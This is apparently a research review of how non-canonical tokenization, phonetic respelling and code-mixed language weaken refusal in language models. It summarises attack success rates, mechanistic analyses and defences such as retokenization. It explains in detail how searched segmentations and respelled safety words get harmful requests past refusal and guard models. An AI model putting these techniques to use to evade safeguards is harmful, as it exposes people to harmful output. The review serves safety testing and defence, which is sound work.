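Some non-canonical tokenizations change one word and others change every word, so experimenters need a measure of distance. In their 2025 work on refusal, Geh and colleagues used a version of edit distance, which counts the steps that turn one sequence into another. Inserting a token costs one and deleting a token costs nothing. For example, the Llama 3 tokenizer normally splits "tokenization" into token/ization. Getting from there to token/iza/tion takes three steps:

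| Step | Sequence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start | token / ization | – |
| Delete "ization" | token | 0 |
| Insert "iza" | token / iza | 1 |
| Insert "tion" | token / iza / tion | 1 |

The distance is 2. In the other direction it is only 1, because "ization" is the only insertion, so testers should always count from the canonical tokenization. The paper's appendix also describes a shortcut that counts new boundaries between tokens, but it gives 1 for this example, so anyone comparing results with the published ones should count insertions.

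The segmentations gard/en and g/ar/den are both at distance 2 from the canonical gar/den, although only g/ar/den has more tokens. Splitting the word into six single letters gives a distance of 6. The distance can never exceed the number of characters in the text.

Most segmentations are a moderate distance from the canonical one. If "lamp" is normally one token and every substring is in the vocabulary, one of its eight segmentations is at distance 0, three are at distance 2, three are at distance 3 and one is at distance 4. For longer strings, Geh and colleagues found that the number of segmentations peaks at a distance of about half the number of characters. A tester who picks segmentations uniformly at random will therefore almost never see one close to the canonical form, so Geh and colleagues sampled at each distance separately.

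### How much models still understand

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models (models trained to answer requests) on 20 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and reading. Their random segmentations only broke canonical tokens into smaller ones, so "garden" could become g/ar/den but not gard/en. They also split all the text into single characters. The table shows the share of normal performance that each model kept.

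| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that did better on ordinary text also coped better with unusual segmentations. The average retention figures are high for models that were not deliberately trained on such input, but some individual scores fell steeply. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, OLMo-2's score dropped from 77.0 to 39.6. Retention figures for multiple-choice tests make models look more robust than they are, because they include the points a model could get by guessing. OLMo-2 kept 51 per cent of its score, but only 28 per cent of the margin above the 25 or so points expected from guessing among four options.

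Comprehension declines gradually as the segmentation gets finer. Zheng and colleagues found a significant negative relation between performance and the number of tokens relative to the canonical sequence. Geh and colleagues found a similar decline in smaller models (Llama 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 2 7B), using only 15 quiz questions but 128 segmentations at each distance from the canonical one. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss, a 29.8 per cent fall in accuracy for a small Llama model trained on canonical text.

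A different segmentation sometimes improves a model's performance. The Llama 3.1 tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so one million becomes 100/000/0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do when they write 1,000,000, the 8B model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent. Splitting text into single characters raised its score at describing code from 68.6 to 82.9 per cent. Some developers therefore have a legitimate reason to send non-canonical input, which matters when a service decides whether to block it.

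### Why fluent answers appear only after instruction tuning

By contrast, base models, which have only been pretrained, produced mostly nonsense when Zheng and colleagues gave them instructions split into single characters. At best, 31.7 per cent of the words in the output were among the 10,000 most common English words. When a user who liked having guests asked for a recipe, one model began its reply "I aam glade tio hear" and went on to mention "gauests", so it had evidently picked up the subject of the request.

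Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B two small tests. In the first, the model had to repeat a word given in non-canonical tokens. The base model succeeded 90.8 per cent of the time and the tuned model 92.0 per cent, so both recognised the words. In the second, the model had to pick out the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but split unusually. The base model scored 48.2 per cent and the tuned model 55.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

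Both versions therefore recover the word's meaning but process the strange segmentation as bad spelling. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it produces more bad spelling. An instruction-tuned model has learned to treat its reply as a separate turn in a conversation, so it writes normally even when the user's text looks misspelled.

Further experiments on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, support this account. After ordinary fine-tuning, 78.6 per cent of the words in its replies to single-character prompts were common English words. Replacing the chat markers with plain "Question" and "Answer" labels did little harm. The figure fell to 7 per cent when the researchers joined instruction and reply with no markers. It was 18.1 per cent when they kept the markers but filled both turns with pieces of a single reply, which taught the model to continue a text rather than answer one.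 The model needed training on real exchanges between two parties, with a clear sign of where one party stopped.

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) reports the same jump in a different task. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo-2 7B programming problems in canonical and non-canonical tokenizations at different stages of its training. Failures on both fell early in pretraining and then dropped sharply at supervised fine-tuning. They say they don't know why performance on both improved together, since the fine-tuning used only canonically tokenized text.

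A base model would respond mostly with garble to a harmful request tokenized into single characters. Developers usually train a model to answer requests and to refuse harmful ones in the same stage, so the stage that makes it refuse also makes it able to clearly answer a request in unusual tokens.

### Languages other than English

The results so far come almost entirely from English, which has a large share of most vocabularies. Ghosh and Jyothi extended the comparison to 27 languages and six tasks. They sampled from all possible segmentations, including those that move a boundary without adding tokens. On average, performance fell by 23.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 9.9 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. When the text was split into single characters, it fell by 41.0, 16.1 and 20.9 per cent respectively.

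Random segmentation did more damage in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi also tested for this effect among questions in the same language, controlling for whether the model had answered the canonical version correctly. In English, the coefficient for fragmentation was −1.11. Taken at face value, each additional token per word multiplies the odds of a correct answer under random segmentation by about 0.33 (e^−1.11). The coefficients for Basque and Italian were only −0.14 and −0.15, so fragmentation predicts the damage much better in some languages than in others.

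Non-canonical sequences are usually longer, and length alone might lower a model's scores. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated one task with segmentations within 5 per cent of the canonical length. Hungarian scores still fell from 78.9 to 71.1 when the sequence was slightly longer than the canonical one, but the difference almost vanished in English (88.0 against 87.9), and French scores rose slightly. Length can't explain the whole loss, but sequences this close to the canonical length may also have few altered words, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of how many words are altered.

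In some languages, a tokenizer may allow few alternative segmentations to test. Qwen3's tokenizer already splits Gujarati almost into single characters, which leaves about 13 possible tokenizations for a typical test sentence, while Gemma's vocabulary allows around 10^60. A tester should count the alternatives before concluding that a model is robust in such a language.

The loss was somewhat smaller for larger models. On a reading task, it fell from 14.6 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 10.8 per cent for the 14-billion version. All of these tasks were harmless, so the study did not test whether refusal also varies by language. A model with a weak comprehension score might also answer harmful requests poorly, but it would not necessarily refuse them.

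### Where models put split words back together

A model that receives "garden" as gard/en has to recover the word before it can use its meaning. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) traced this recovery through the layers of Llama 2 7B. The researchers split words that are normally one token into two to five pieces, then compared the model's internal values at the last piece with the embedding of the whole word. The whole word was the closest match in at least one layer for 93.2 per cent of the words, and in the best single layer, about halfway through the model, for just over 80 per cent. When the researchers introduced a typing error instead, the figure was about 40 per cent.

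As a language model forms a representation of a whole word, it loses information about the word's individual tokens. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found that this loss happens rapidly in the early layers, at the position of the word's last token.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traces how a model combines the pieces of a split word. The researchers copied internal values from one run of a model into another and observed what changed. In Llama 2 7B, the pieces are mostly combined in the second of 32 layers. Attention, which moves information between positions, first carries a weak signal from the earlier piece to the last one. The feed-forward part of the layer, which works on each position separately, then combines that signal with the last piece. The researchers paired splits that the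 model could reassemble with splits that it couldn't. When the paired splits had different first pieces, copying only this attention signal from the successful run into the failed one closed 53 per cent of the gap between them. The same two steps appeared in twelve models from eight families, within the first 6 to 30 per cent of their layers.

Other work also places this process in the early layers. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models recovered fewer words when the characters of a word were stopped from exchanging information in those layers. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) finds traces of the process in a model's weights, without running the model.

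A model can recognise a word from some splits but not others. Both ad/vanced and advance/d spell "advanced", and both are at distance 2 from the single token. After ad/vanced, Llama 2 predicts almost the same continuations as after the whole word, such as "technology". After advance/d, it predicts "raft", apparently because it reads the d as the start of "draft". The model can also put together fo/lder but has trouble with fo/od. Busigin and Pinter ranked splits by how closely the internal values in the model's later layers resembled those for the whole word. The most likely next token was the same as for the whole word 78 per cent of the time in the most similar fifth of splits and 24 per cent of the time in the least similar fifth.

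Distance is a crude guide to comprehension, because two segmentations at the same distance can have opposite effects on a word. Testers who have the model's weights can do better. Busigin and Pinter trained a simple linear classifier on early-layer values to predict whether the model would recover a word. Given one word the model recovered and one it didn't, both from ordinary text, the classifier scores the recovered word higher about 97 per cent of the time. If the model recovers the important words in a harmful request and still answers, the tester can rule out confusion about those words as the reason.

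Even when a model recovers from an unusual segmentation, small differences remain in its internal representations. Jain and colleagues compared OLMo-2's representations of the same programming problems under canonical and non-canonical segmentations. During pretraining, the two moved closer together in every layer they examined except the last, where the average difference grew. Later processing, presumably including whatever determines whether the model refuses, therefore uses a representation close, but not identical, to the normal one.

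### What happens to refusal

Geh and colleagues tested refusal in the same three small models, using three published sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 requests), Malicious (100) and Masterkey (45). They changed only the segmentation of each request. For each request they generated 32 replies and graded them with StrongREJECT, an automated system that scores replies from 0 to 1, giving low scores to refusals and useless answers and high scores to relevant answers to the harmful question. The table shows the average score for the canonical tokenization, then for the altered one.

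| Model | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 → 0.275 | 0.176 → 0.517 | 0.272 → 0.451 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 → 0.150 | 0.042 → 0.104 | 0.219 → 0.290 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 → 0.214 | 0.036 → 0.238 | 0.231 → 0.370 |

The score rose in all nine cases. These are average grades, so 0.275 doesn't mean that Llama 3 answered 27.5 per cent of the requests. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate each reply for harm from 1 to 5 and counted the replies with the top rating. On AdvBench, that share rose from 1.06 to 23.65 per cent for Llama 3, from 0.55 to 6.14 per cent for Gemma 2, and from 0.29 to 10.79 per cent for OLMo 2. For Gemma 2 on the Malicious set, it reached only 1.44 per cent, so many of the replies that raised the model's StrongREJECT score must have been partial or weak.

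An automated search picked the altered segmentations because they made a compliant reply more likely. The table therefore shows what a determined attacker with access to the model's probabilities could achieve, but not what happens when a request is segmented unusually by accident, for example after a developer replaces the tokenizer.

There is far less evidence for random segmentations. Geh and colleagues plotted the StrongREJECT score against distance from the canonical segmentation, with 16 segmentations at each distance and 32 replies to each. The canonical segmentation tended to score lowest. Llama 3's score rose with distance and then fell, probably because the model was losing the meaning of the request, while OLMo 2's score kept rising. But the plot covers only one request, which asked for malware. Another request might produce a different curve, so testers shouldn't use this curve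 to choose a "safe" distance.

Geh and colleagues also tested three established methods that add text to a request or wrap it in a story. On AdvBench, none scored above 0.073 against Llama 3, well below the 0.275 from segmentation alone. Against Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, the best scored 0.429 and 0.447, well above segmentation. Combining methods sometimes produced much higher scores. One text-based attack scored 0.239 against OLMo 2 on its own and 0.670 when the harmful request inside it was also in non-canonical tokens.

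In Llama 3, the combinations did worse than segmentation alone. Geh and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the model on known attacks, intentionally or not. If so, the suspicious wording would prompt a refusal that the plain request in unusual tokens avoided. A model that resists hostile wording can evidently still be vulnerable to hostile segmentation, so results from one kind of test don't carry over to the other.

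The same segmentations also let more harmful requests past two guard models. In another experiment, the researchers took harmless requests and appended an instruction to print something offensive, in 440 combinations. The models followed the instruction more often when it was in non-canonical tokens than in canonical ones. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found that knowledge that developers have edited or removed can resurface in a model when the same question is segmented differently.

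### Does the amount of training explain it?

Geh and colleagues attribute their result to the difference in scale between pretraining and safety training. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of text, from which the model learns to understand words even in segmentations it has rarely or never seen. Safety training uses much less data, nearly all of it in the canonical segmentation, so refusal generalizes less well to other segmentations. The model would then understand a request in unusual tokens but not refuse it.

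There is good evidence that models learn to read unusual segmentations during pretraining. Zheng and colleagues tested a base model, before any instruction or safety training, and found that it could repeat more than 90 per cent of the words it received in unusual tokens. Jain and colleagues found that the internal differences between segmentations shrank during pretraining.

The other half is harder to defend, because supervised fine-tuning also involves only a small amount of training on canonically segmented text. Zheng and colleagues found that this training teaches a model to treat the prompt as someone else's turn and answer it in clean prose, and that the model still does so when the prompt is split into single characters. If a small amount of canonical training can teach a model to answer unusually segmented input properly, the amount of training can't by itself explain why the model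 fails to refuse it. Refusal must also differ from answering in some other way.

One possible difference is that every fine-tuning example teaches the model to answer fluently, but only a small share teach it to refuse. Refusing also depends on what the request says. A model that misreads a word or two can still reply fluently, but it has no reason to refuse if one of those words was what made the request harmful. Busigin and Pinter didn't test harmful requests, but their failed splits show that a model can misread a single word. A model that misread the harmful word would probably give a harmless or irrelevant answer, which StrongREJECT should score low. Such misreadings could explain some of the missing refusals but not the detailed harmful answers.

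Another possible explanation is that the model mistakes an unusual segmentation for bad spelling. It may then respond as it would to a careless or informal writer, and such writers seldom appear in safety training. If so, real misspellings should weaken refusal in much the same way, which testers can check without access to token identifiers.

The search also accounts for part of the effect. An attacker has so many segmentations to choose from that they can look for the few on which refusal fails, even if it holds on nearly all the others. The published scores don't measure how often refusal fails on average. Measuring that would require running random segmentations over a complete set of requests, along with a comprehension test. Until someone does this, training scale is a plausible but incomplete explanation, and a developer shouldn't assume that more safety data of the usual kind would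 fix the problem.

### Setting up a test that separates refusal from confusion

Before sending a non-canonical token sequence to a model, a tester should decode it and check that the result matches the original text byte for byte, since a lost space would make this a test of altered spelling instead of segmentation. Only the segmentation of the user's message should change. Ghosh and Jyothi left the system prompt and control tokens alone, which is sensible here too because altering a control token could change how the model processes the whole conversation.

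Testers should send each harmful request to the model several times in its canonical segmentation and several times in each of a number of other segmentations, sampled at different distances from the canonical one. Repeating the canonical version shows how much the answers vary when the segmentation stays the same. Testers should also ask harmless questions with known answers, similar in length to the harmful requests and split in the same way, to measure how much comprehension remains at each distance.

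If the model still answers the harmless questions accurately but gives more harmful answers, refusal has failed to carry over to the new segmentation. If accuracy collapses and the replies to harmful requests turn into gibberish, refusals are missing mostly because the model can't process the text. The grader must distinguish refusals, real answers and nonsense, which it can't do by searching for opening phrases.

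An average over random segmentations describes accidental exposure, but an attacker can keep trying. Jain and colleagues use a measure for programming problems that adapts well to this: the chance that at least one of k segmentations succeeds. Suppose that a random segmentation gets a harmful answer 3 per cent of the time and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one harmful answer in 32 attempts is

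1 − (1 − 0.03)^32 ≈ 0.62.

Real attempts on the same request aren't independent, since some requests are easier to get answered than others, so testers should measure this figure directly. Reports should give both figures, because the 3 per cent alone would greatly understate the risk from a patient attacker and the 62 per cent alone would exaggerate the danger to ordinary users.

### Accepting only text and tokenizing it again

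The obvious defence is to keep non-canonical sequences away from the model. A service can do this by accepting only text. If it has to accept identifiers, it can decode them into text and run the tokenizer on the result, which Geh and colleagues call retokenization. (Jain and colleagues use the same word for the opposite step, replacing a canonical sequence with a non-canonical one, so readers of this literature need to check which is meant.)

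This takes little compute and needs no retraining. It also stops any attack that changes only the segmentation, however sophisticated the search behind it, because every version of the request becomes the same token sequence before it reaches the model. The service has to apply it to everything that enters the model as text, including earlier replies stored as token identifiers. However, customers lose some control. Some need token-level access for fine-tuning or computing embeddings, and others may want a segmentation that improves arithmetic.

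A repair like GlitchPatch replaces badly learned tokens with non-canonical spellings, but the bad tokens come back if the service tokenizes the text again afterward. The repair therefore has to run last, and developers should test refusal on the token sequences that reach the model.

Another difficulty is that some vocabularies have several identifiers for the same string. In Gemma 2, for example, identifiers 330 and 235317 both decode to the letter q. Geh and colleagues counted 8,381 such conflicting pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. The larger numbers probably exaggerate the problem, because they count pairs. If 787 tokens all decode to the same string, they form 787 × 786 / 2 = 309,291 pairs, which is close to the Llama 3 total. A likely candidate for such a string is the replacement symbol that software displays for an incomplete character, since many tokens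 hold only part of a character.

Decoding loses information when two identifiers stand for the same text. The tokenizer still produces one fixed sequence for the decoded text, so an attacker can't use a spare identifier for q to get around a complete retokenization. But the service can't recover the identifiers that a legitimate customer sent, and it may damage the text if it decodes incomplete characters one token at a time. Duplicate identifiers can also defeat a simpler check that compares only token boundaries, because swapping one identifier for q with the other changes the model's input without moving a boundary. A service that rejects non-canonical input instead of converting it should therefore compare the identifiers themselves.

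Baser and colleagues point out that once a model's weights are public, anyone can run it on their own computer and skip the conversion. A company that hosts an open model can still use the defence to protect its own service, but the model's developer can't impose it on everyone who downloads the files. Geh and colleagues conclude that a full solution may require developers to build safety into pretraining, so that refusal carries over to different segmentations as understanding does.

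## Testing misspelled and informally spelled requests

A service that accepts only text can stop users from submitting "garden" as the nonstandard token split gard/en, but they can still type "gadren". The tokenizer splits the misspelling as it would any other text, so the token sequence is canonical, meaning that decoding and retokenizing it gives the same token identifiers. Users can therefore send misspelled requests to any hosted model that accepts text.

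A respelling test is weaker evidence about the cause of a failure, though, because it changes the characters as well as the tokens. Jain and colleagues compared typing errors with changes to the tokens alone on the same programming problems. When they gave OLMo-2 7B many versions of each prompt, it solved more problems with typing errors than with non-canonical splits of the correct text. If typing errors mattered only because they move token boundaries, the results should have been much closer, so a large part of the effect probably comes from the changed text itself. The comparison is slightly uneven because the non-canonical prompts were longer. Over pretraining, the average effect of typing errors inside the model shrank in every plotted layer except the last, as it did for non-canonical splits.

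### One set of requests in three spellings

Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, studied the informal spelling of text messages, where "design" might become "dezain". They wrote three versions of each of 460 harmful questions, 20 from each of 23 categories. The English version turned the question into a hypothetical scenario. The mixed version put much of the scenario into Hindi, written in Latin letters, and kept some English words. The phonetic version respelled the mixed version's sensitive words by hand so that they still sounded right. These respellings affected about 11 per cent of each prompt.

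Four models answered every version at six settings of temperature, which controls how random a reply is. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four, judged whether each reply was harmful. This meant it graded its own replies too, but its grades agreed well with human annotators' grades on two samples (correlations of 0.86 and 0.80).

A model that can't read a strange spelling may produce something harmful that has little to do with the request. The judge therefore also labelled each reply as a refusal, a relevant answer or an irrelevant one, using the English version of the prompt for comparison. The relevance rate for a prompt is

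relevant answers / (relevant answers + irrelevant answers).

Refusals drop out. If a prompt's six replies include three refusals, two relevant answers and one irrelevant answer, its relevance rate is 2/3. These are the averages over all 460 prompts:

| Model | Success: English | Success: mixed | Success: phonetic | Relevance: English | Relevance: mixed | Relevance: phonetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
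| GPT-4o-mini | 10.4% | 24.8% | 49.7% | 100% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.9% | 34.3% | 62.8% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 94.6% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 24.5% | 65.0% | 54.7% | 98.4% | 89.4% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6% | 74.1% | 68.0% | 98.8% | 94.0% | 74.5% |

GPT-4o-mini and Llama gave more harmful answers at each step, and nearly all their answers stayed on the subject, so they evidently understood the requests they answered. Gemma became much less safe when the requests included Hindi, but respelling lowered the attack success rate by ten points, and a third of Gemma's answers did not address the request. Mistral had already answered two thirds of the requests when they were in plain English, so it had little refusal behaviour left to weaken. For Gemma and Mistral, respelling seems to have damaged comprehension more than safety.

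Mixing in Hindi accounts for a large part of the increase even in the models that fit the theory best. It produced 14 of the 39 points that GPT-4o-mini gained between the English and phonetic versions, and half of Llama's 57. The remaining points may not all come from spelling, because the phonetic prompts can also contain more Hindi than the mixed ones. In the example that Aswal and Jaiswal print in full, several words that are English in the mixed version, such as "specific" and "purpose", are Hindi in the phonetic one. The study also did not test respelled English without Hindi, which would have been the simplest way to isolate the effect of spelling.

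The researchers repeated the tests with four jailbreak templates, stock instructions that tell a model, for example, to play a character without rules. With a template, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers to at most 18 per cent of the phonetic prompts. Llama's highest rate with any template was 22 per cent, and with that template the three versions scored almost the same. On Llama 3, altered segmentations also worked better alone than inside a known attack. Gemma and Mistral, by contrast, gave harmful answers to at least 80 per cent of the requests with templates, even in normal English. A tester who used only templates would have missed the effect of spelling in all four models.

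Respelling also helped with harmful image requests to GPT-4o-mini and to Nano Banana Pro, a Google system based on Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gave a less obvious result. Its refusals fell from 34 in English to 23 in the phonetic version, but a separate content filter blocked 53 requests instead of 39, and overall success didn't rise. Someone who recorded only the final outcome would have concluded that the model's own refusals had held. (Filters are no guarantee, and OpenAI's moderation tool missed most of the phonetic text prompts.)

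### Did splitting the words hide them?

To find out why refusal failed, Aswal and Jaiswal estimated how much each token in a prompt pushed Llama-3-8B towards refusing. They used integrated gradients, a method that moves from a neutral input to the real one in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token along the way. For input i, the score is

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

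where x is the real input, x′ the neutral one, and α runs from 0 to 1 between them. F measures how strongly the model favours a given reply, in this case a refusal that typically began "I cannot provide". A token with a high score makes the refusal more likely.

In an English prompt about hate speech, "hate" and "speech" had high scores from the embeddings up to layer 16. The mixed prompt, which keeps both words in English, gave similar results. The phonetic prompt changes "hate" to "haet", which the tokenizer splits into "ha" and "et", and the sensitive words no longer had high scores. Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that splitting such a word into harmless-looking pieces stops it from triggering a refusal, although the model can still read it.

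That is plausible, but the analysis supports it only weakly. The researchers looked only at prompts that seldom succeeded in the mixed version and succeeded at least half the time in the phonetic one, so they were bound to find some difference. They also left out every token with a score between −0.20 and 0.20, which is a problem for split words because their influence may be spread over several tokens. For example, if a word that scores 0.9 as one token is split into five tokens scoring 0.18 each, all five disappear from the chart even though the word's total influence is the same. The researchers could have avoided this by adding up the scores of each word's tokens before applying the cut-off.

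Another problem with the printed example is that the phonetic prompt replaces "discrimination" with the Hindi word "bhedbhaav" instead of misspelling it. The caption also lists "speech" among the words that lost influence, though its spelling didn't change. If it did lose influence, its own segmentation can't be the cause, because its tokens are the same as before.

### How to read a failed probe

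A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal values to see what information is in them. Aswal and Jaiswal averaged Llama's values over all the tokens in a prompt and, at every layer, trained a probe to separate the harmful English prompts from harmless ones. For an average h, the probe estimates

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where training sets the weights w and the threshold b. They then applied the English probes to phonetic prompts without retraining them.

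Accuracy on English prompts was about 99 per cent at every layer. Accuracy on phonetic prompts started at chance, about 50 per cent, rose to as much as 99 per cent between layers 7 and 17, and was near 50 per cent again from layer 24 to the last layer, 32. The researchers take this to mean that the middle layers represent harm the same way however the prompt is spelled, but the later layers do not.

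But a probe can fail when the information is still there. Suppose a late layer gives harmful English prompts a value of 2 and harmless ones −2, so the probe puts its boundary at 0. If harmful phonetic prompts get 6 and harmless ones 3, the probe classifies them all as harmful and is right half the time, although a boundary at 4.5 would separate them perfectly. If both kinds of phonetic prompt got 3, no boundary would separate them, but the probe would still be right half the time, so 50 per cent accuracy alone doesn't show whether the information is missing.

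Testers can find out why a probe trained on English fails on phonetic prompts with little extra work. They can first keep the direction w that the probe learned from English and refit only the threshold. If that works, the boundary has moved. If it doesn't, they can train a new probe on some phonetic prompts and test it on others. If the new probe works, the model represents the difference along another direction. If it also fails, the information may be gone, or at least no longer in a form that a linear classifier can use.

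The English probes may also have detected something other than harm. The harmless prompts came from Databricks Dolly, a general collection of instructions, and probably differed from the harmful ones in subject and vocabulary. The probes were 99 per cent accurate at the embedding layer, before the model had done any processing, which suggests that word choice alone separated the two sets. Harmless prompts containing alarming words, like the question about killing a Python process, would have made a better comparison.

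Even a good probe of harm would not show whether the model uses that information to refuse. In one of Aswal and Jaiswal's experiments, training the late layers to treat the two spellings alike restored the probe's accuracy but lowered the attack success rate only from 46 to 40 per cent. A possible reason is that, as *HARC* (2026) reports for Llama-3.1-8B, the directions that track harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers. When two directions are nearly at right angles, an input can score high on one without scoring high on the other.

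Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, found signs of such a gap across languages. They trained separate probes for each language, so the results didn't depend on a boundary learned from English. The probes could pick out harmful prompts in languages such as Hindi and Turkish, where the models often complied. However, the prompts were ordinary translations, and nobody has yet shown the same for misspelled English.

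### From the first token to the late layers

Li, Liu and Wu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, tested the fragmentation theory on five model families with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They watched the very start of the reply, where a model that is about to refuse gives a high score to a typical opening of a refusal. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, had earlier built an attack on the gap between refusing and agreeing. In its simplest form, the gap is

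g = z(refusing token) − z(agreeing token),

where z is the score, or logit, that the model gives to a possible next token. With g = 2, the refusing token is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the agreeing one. With g = −1, it is only 0.37 times as likely. A flip is a change from favouring refusal to favouring agreement.

An automated search altered the characters of safety-related words so that the tokenizer would split them. The test prompts came from HarmBench, a published set of harmful requests. On 80 to 100 per cent of the prompts that the models had refused, the altered spelling flipped the first token of the reply away from a refusal. Only 48 per cent of those flips led to harmful output, with a range of 29 to 65 per cent between models. These figures imply that the models gave harmful answers to roughly four in ten of the prompts they had refused, which is a serious failure rate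 but far below the flip rate.

How well the gap predicts behaviour also varies by model. Given one harmful and one harmless reply, the gap ranks them correctly 84 per cent of the time overall but only 66 per cent in the worst case, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A tester can use it to choose which prompts to run in full. The full replies also need careful grading, because the choice of judge raised or lowered success rates by up to 18 percentage points, though it hardly changed their order. A search chose the spellings, so the results apply to a capable attacker rather than to a user who types badly.

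To see where in the model the refusal signal breaks down, Li and colleagues used activation patching, the method of copying internal values between runs that Busigin and Pinter applied to split words. Here the saved values come from the original prompt and replace those at one layer during a run on the respelled prompt. If refusal returns, that layer carried something that the respelled run lacked. One can express the effect as

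recovered share = (g patched − g respelled) / (g original − g respelled).

Suppose the gap is 4 for the original prompt and −2 for the respelled one. If patching a layer raises the respelled prompt's gap to 2.5, the patch has recovered 4.5 of the 6 lost points, or 75 per cent.

The disruption was in roughly the last 30 per cent of the layers, or about the last ten in a 32-layer model. Busigin and Pinter found that models put split words back together within the first 30 per cent. So the models may well have recovered the words and still not refused, which would agree with the high relevance rates for GPT-4o-mini and Llama. However, values close to the output already contain most of the model's decision, so patching them in tends to restore a refusal wherever the problem started. The patching result shows where the refusal signal differs, but the cause could lie in an earlier layer.

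Li and colleagues also searched 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets for deliberately fragmented prompts and found none. To check the search, they tried it on prompts with known fragmentation, and it caught at least 99 per cent of those altered as heavily as in an attack. If the 30,000 were a random sample, the true share of such prompts would almost certainly be below 0.01 per cent, because with a larger share the chance of finding none would be under 5 per cent:

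(1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 0.05.

This supports the idea that models never learn to refuse fragmented requests. But developers often keep their own safety data private, and the public datasets may lack many other kinds of unusual writing. Training on fragmented prompts also did not reliably fix the problem, so their absence from the training data is at most part of the explanation.

### Failures without any misspelling

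Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, found large effects with standard spelling. They mixed English with each of ten other languages, using about 40 per cent English and 60 per cent the other language. On harmful questions that were not specific to one culture, the average attack success rate rose from 9.2 to 67.6 per cent for phi-4B, from 27.8 to 49.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 18.2 to 72.1 for Mistral-7B. The highest rate for phi-4B, 84.3 per cent, came from German, a common language that uses the Latin alphabet.

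They blame the mixing of languages, which they say draws the model's attention away from the harmful words. To measure this, they ranked the words in each prompt by influence on the reply and scored each one as 1 divided by its rank. Dropping from first to fourth place lowers a word's score by 0.75, while dropping from sixth to ninth lowers it by only about 0.06, so the measure mostly reflects changes among the top few words. When a safe answer in English became a harmful one in mixed language, the harmful words had lost influence. In one Bengali example, the scores of "destruction", "immigrants" and "waste" fell by 0.4 to 0.6 even though these words were still in ordinary English. Fragmentation can't have caused that directly, since the tokenizer had no reason to split these words differently.

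Banerjee and colleagues then translated selected words and left the rest of the question in English. They measured each word's toxicity by how far an automated rater's toxicity score fell when they removed the word. Fully mixed Bengali prompts had succeeded against Mistral 64 per cent of the time. With only the most toxic word translated, prompts succeeded 28 per cent of the time, and with the top two translated, 18 per cent, close to the 20 per cent for plain English. Translating moderately toxic words had a much larger effect. Those prompts succeeded about 64 to 65 per cent of the time on average across the languages, compared with 72 per cent for full mixing. They conclude that the context around the toxic words matters more than the words themselves.

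Li and colleagues came to nearly the opposite view, because their targeted changes showed that the disruption happened at the safety words. But the experiments differ, because a respelled word keeps its meaning if the model can decode it, while a translated one may not. In one of the printed examples, "psychopaths" became a Bengali word for mad people, and the model replied with a rather innocent account of people pretending to be mad. A judge would rate this as harmless even though the model didn't refuse. Without a measure of relevance, nobody can tell how many of the apparently safe answers came from similar misunderstandings.

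The opposite mistake may have inflated the success rates in *Minionese*. Ifebi and colleagues also kept most of each prompt in English and translated only the words that made it harmful. Against Llama-3.1-8B, this succeeded 82 per cent of the time with Yoruba and 85 per cent with Zulu. But they counted every coherent reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, so a reply could count even if the model hadn't understood the harmful words. Some of the disagreement between the two studies may come from how they score confused answers.

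Standard spelling doesn't guarantee familiar tokens either. English dominates most tokenizer vocabularies, so a tokenizer is likely to split a Hindi word written in Latin letters into several pieces. The mixed prompts therefore changed both the language and the segmentation, so a fault in the tokenizer may have contributed to their success.

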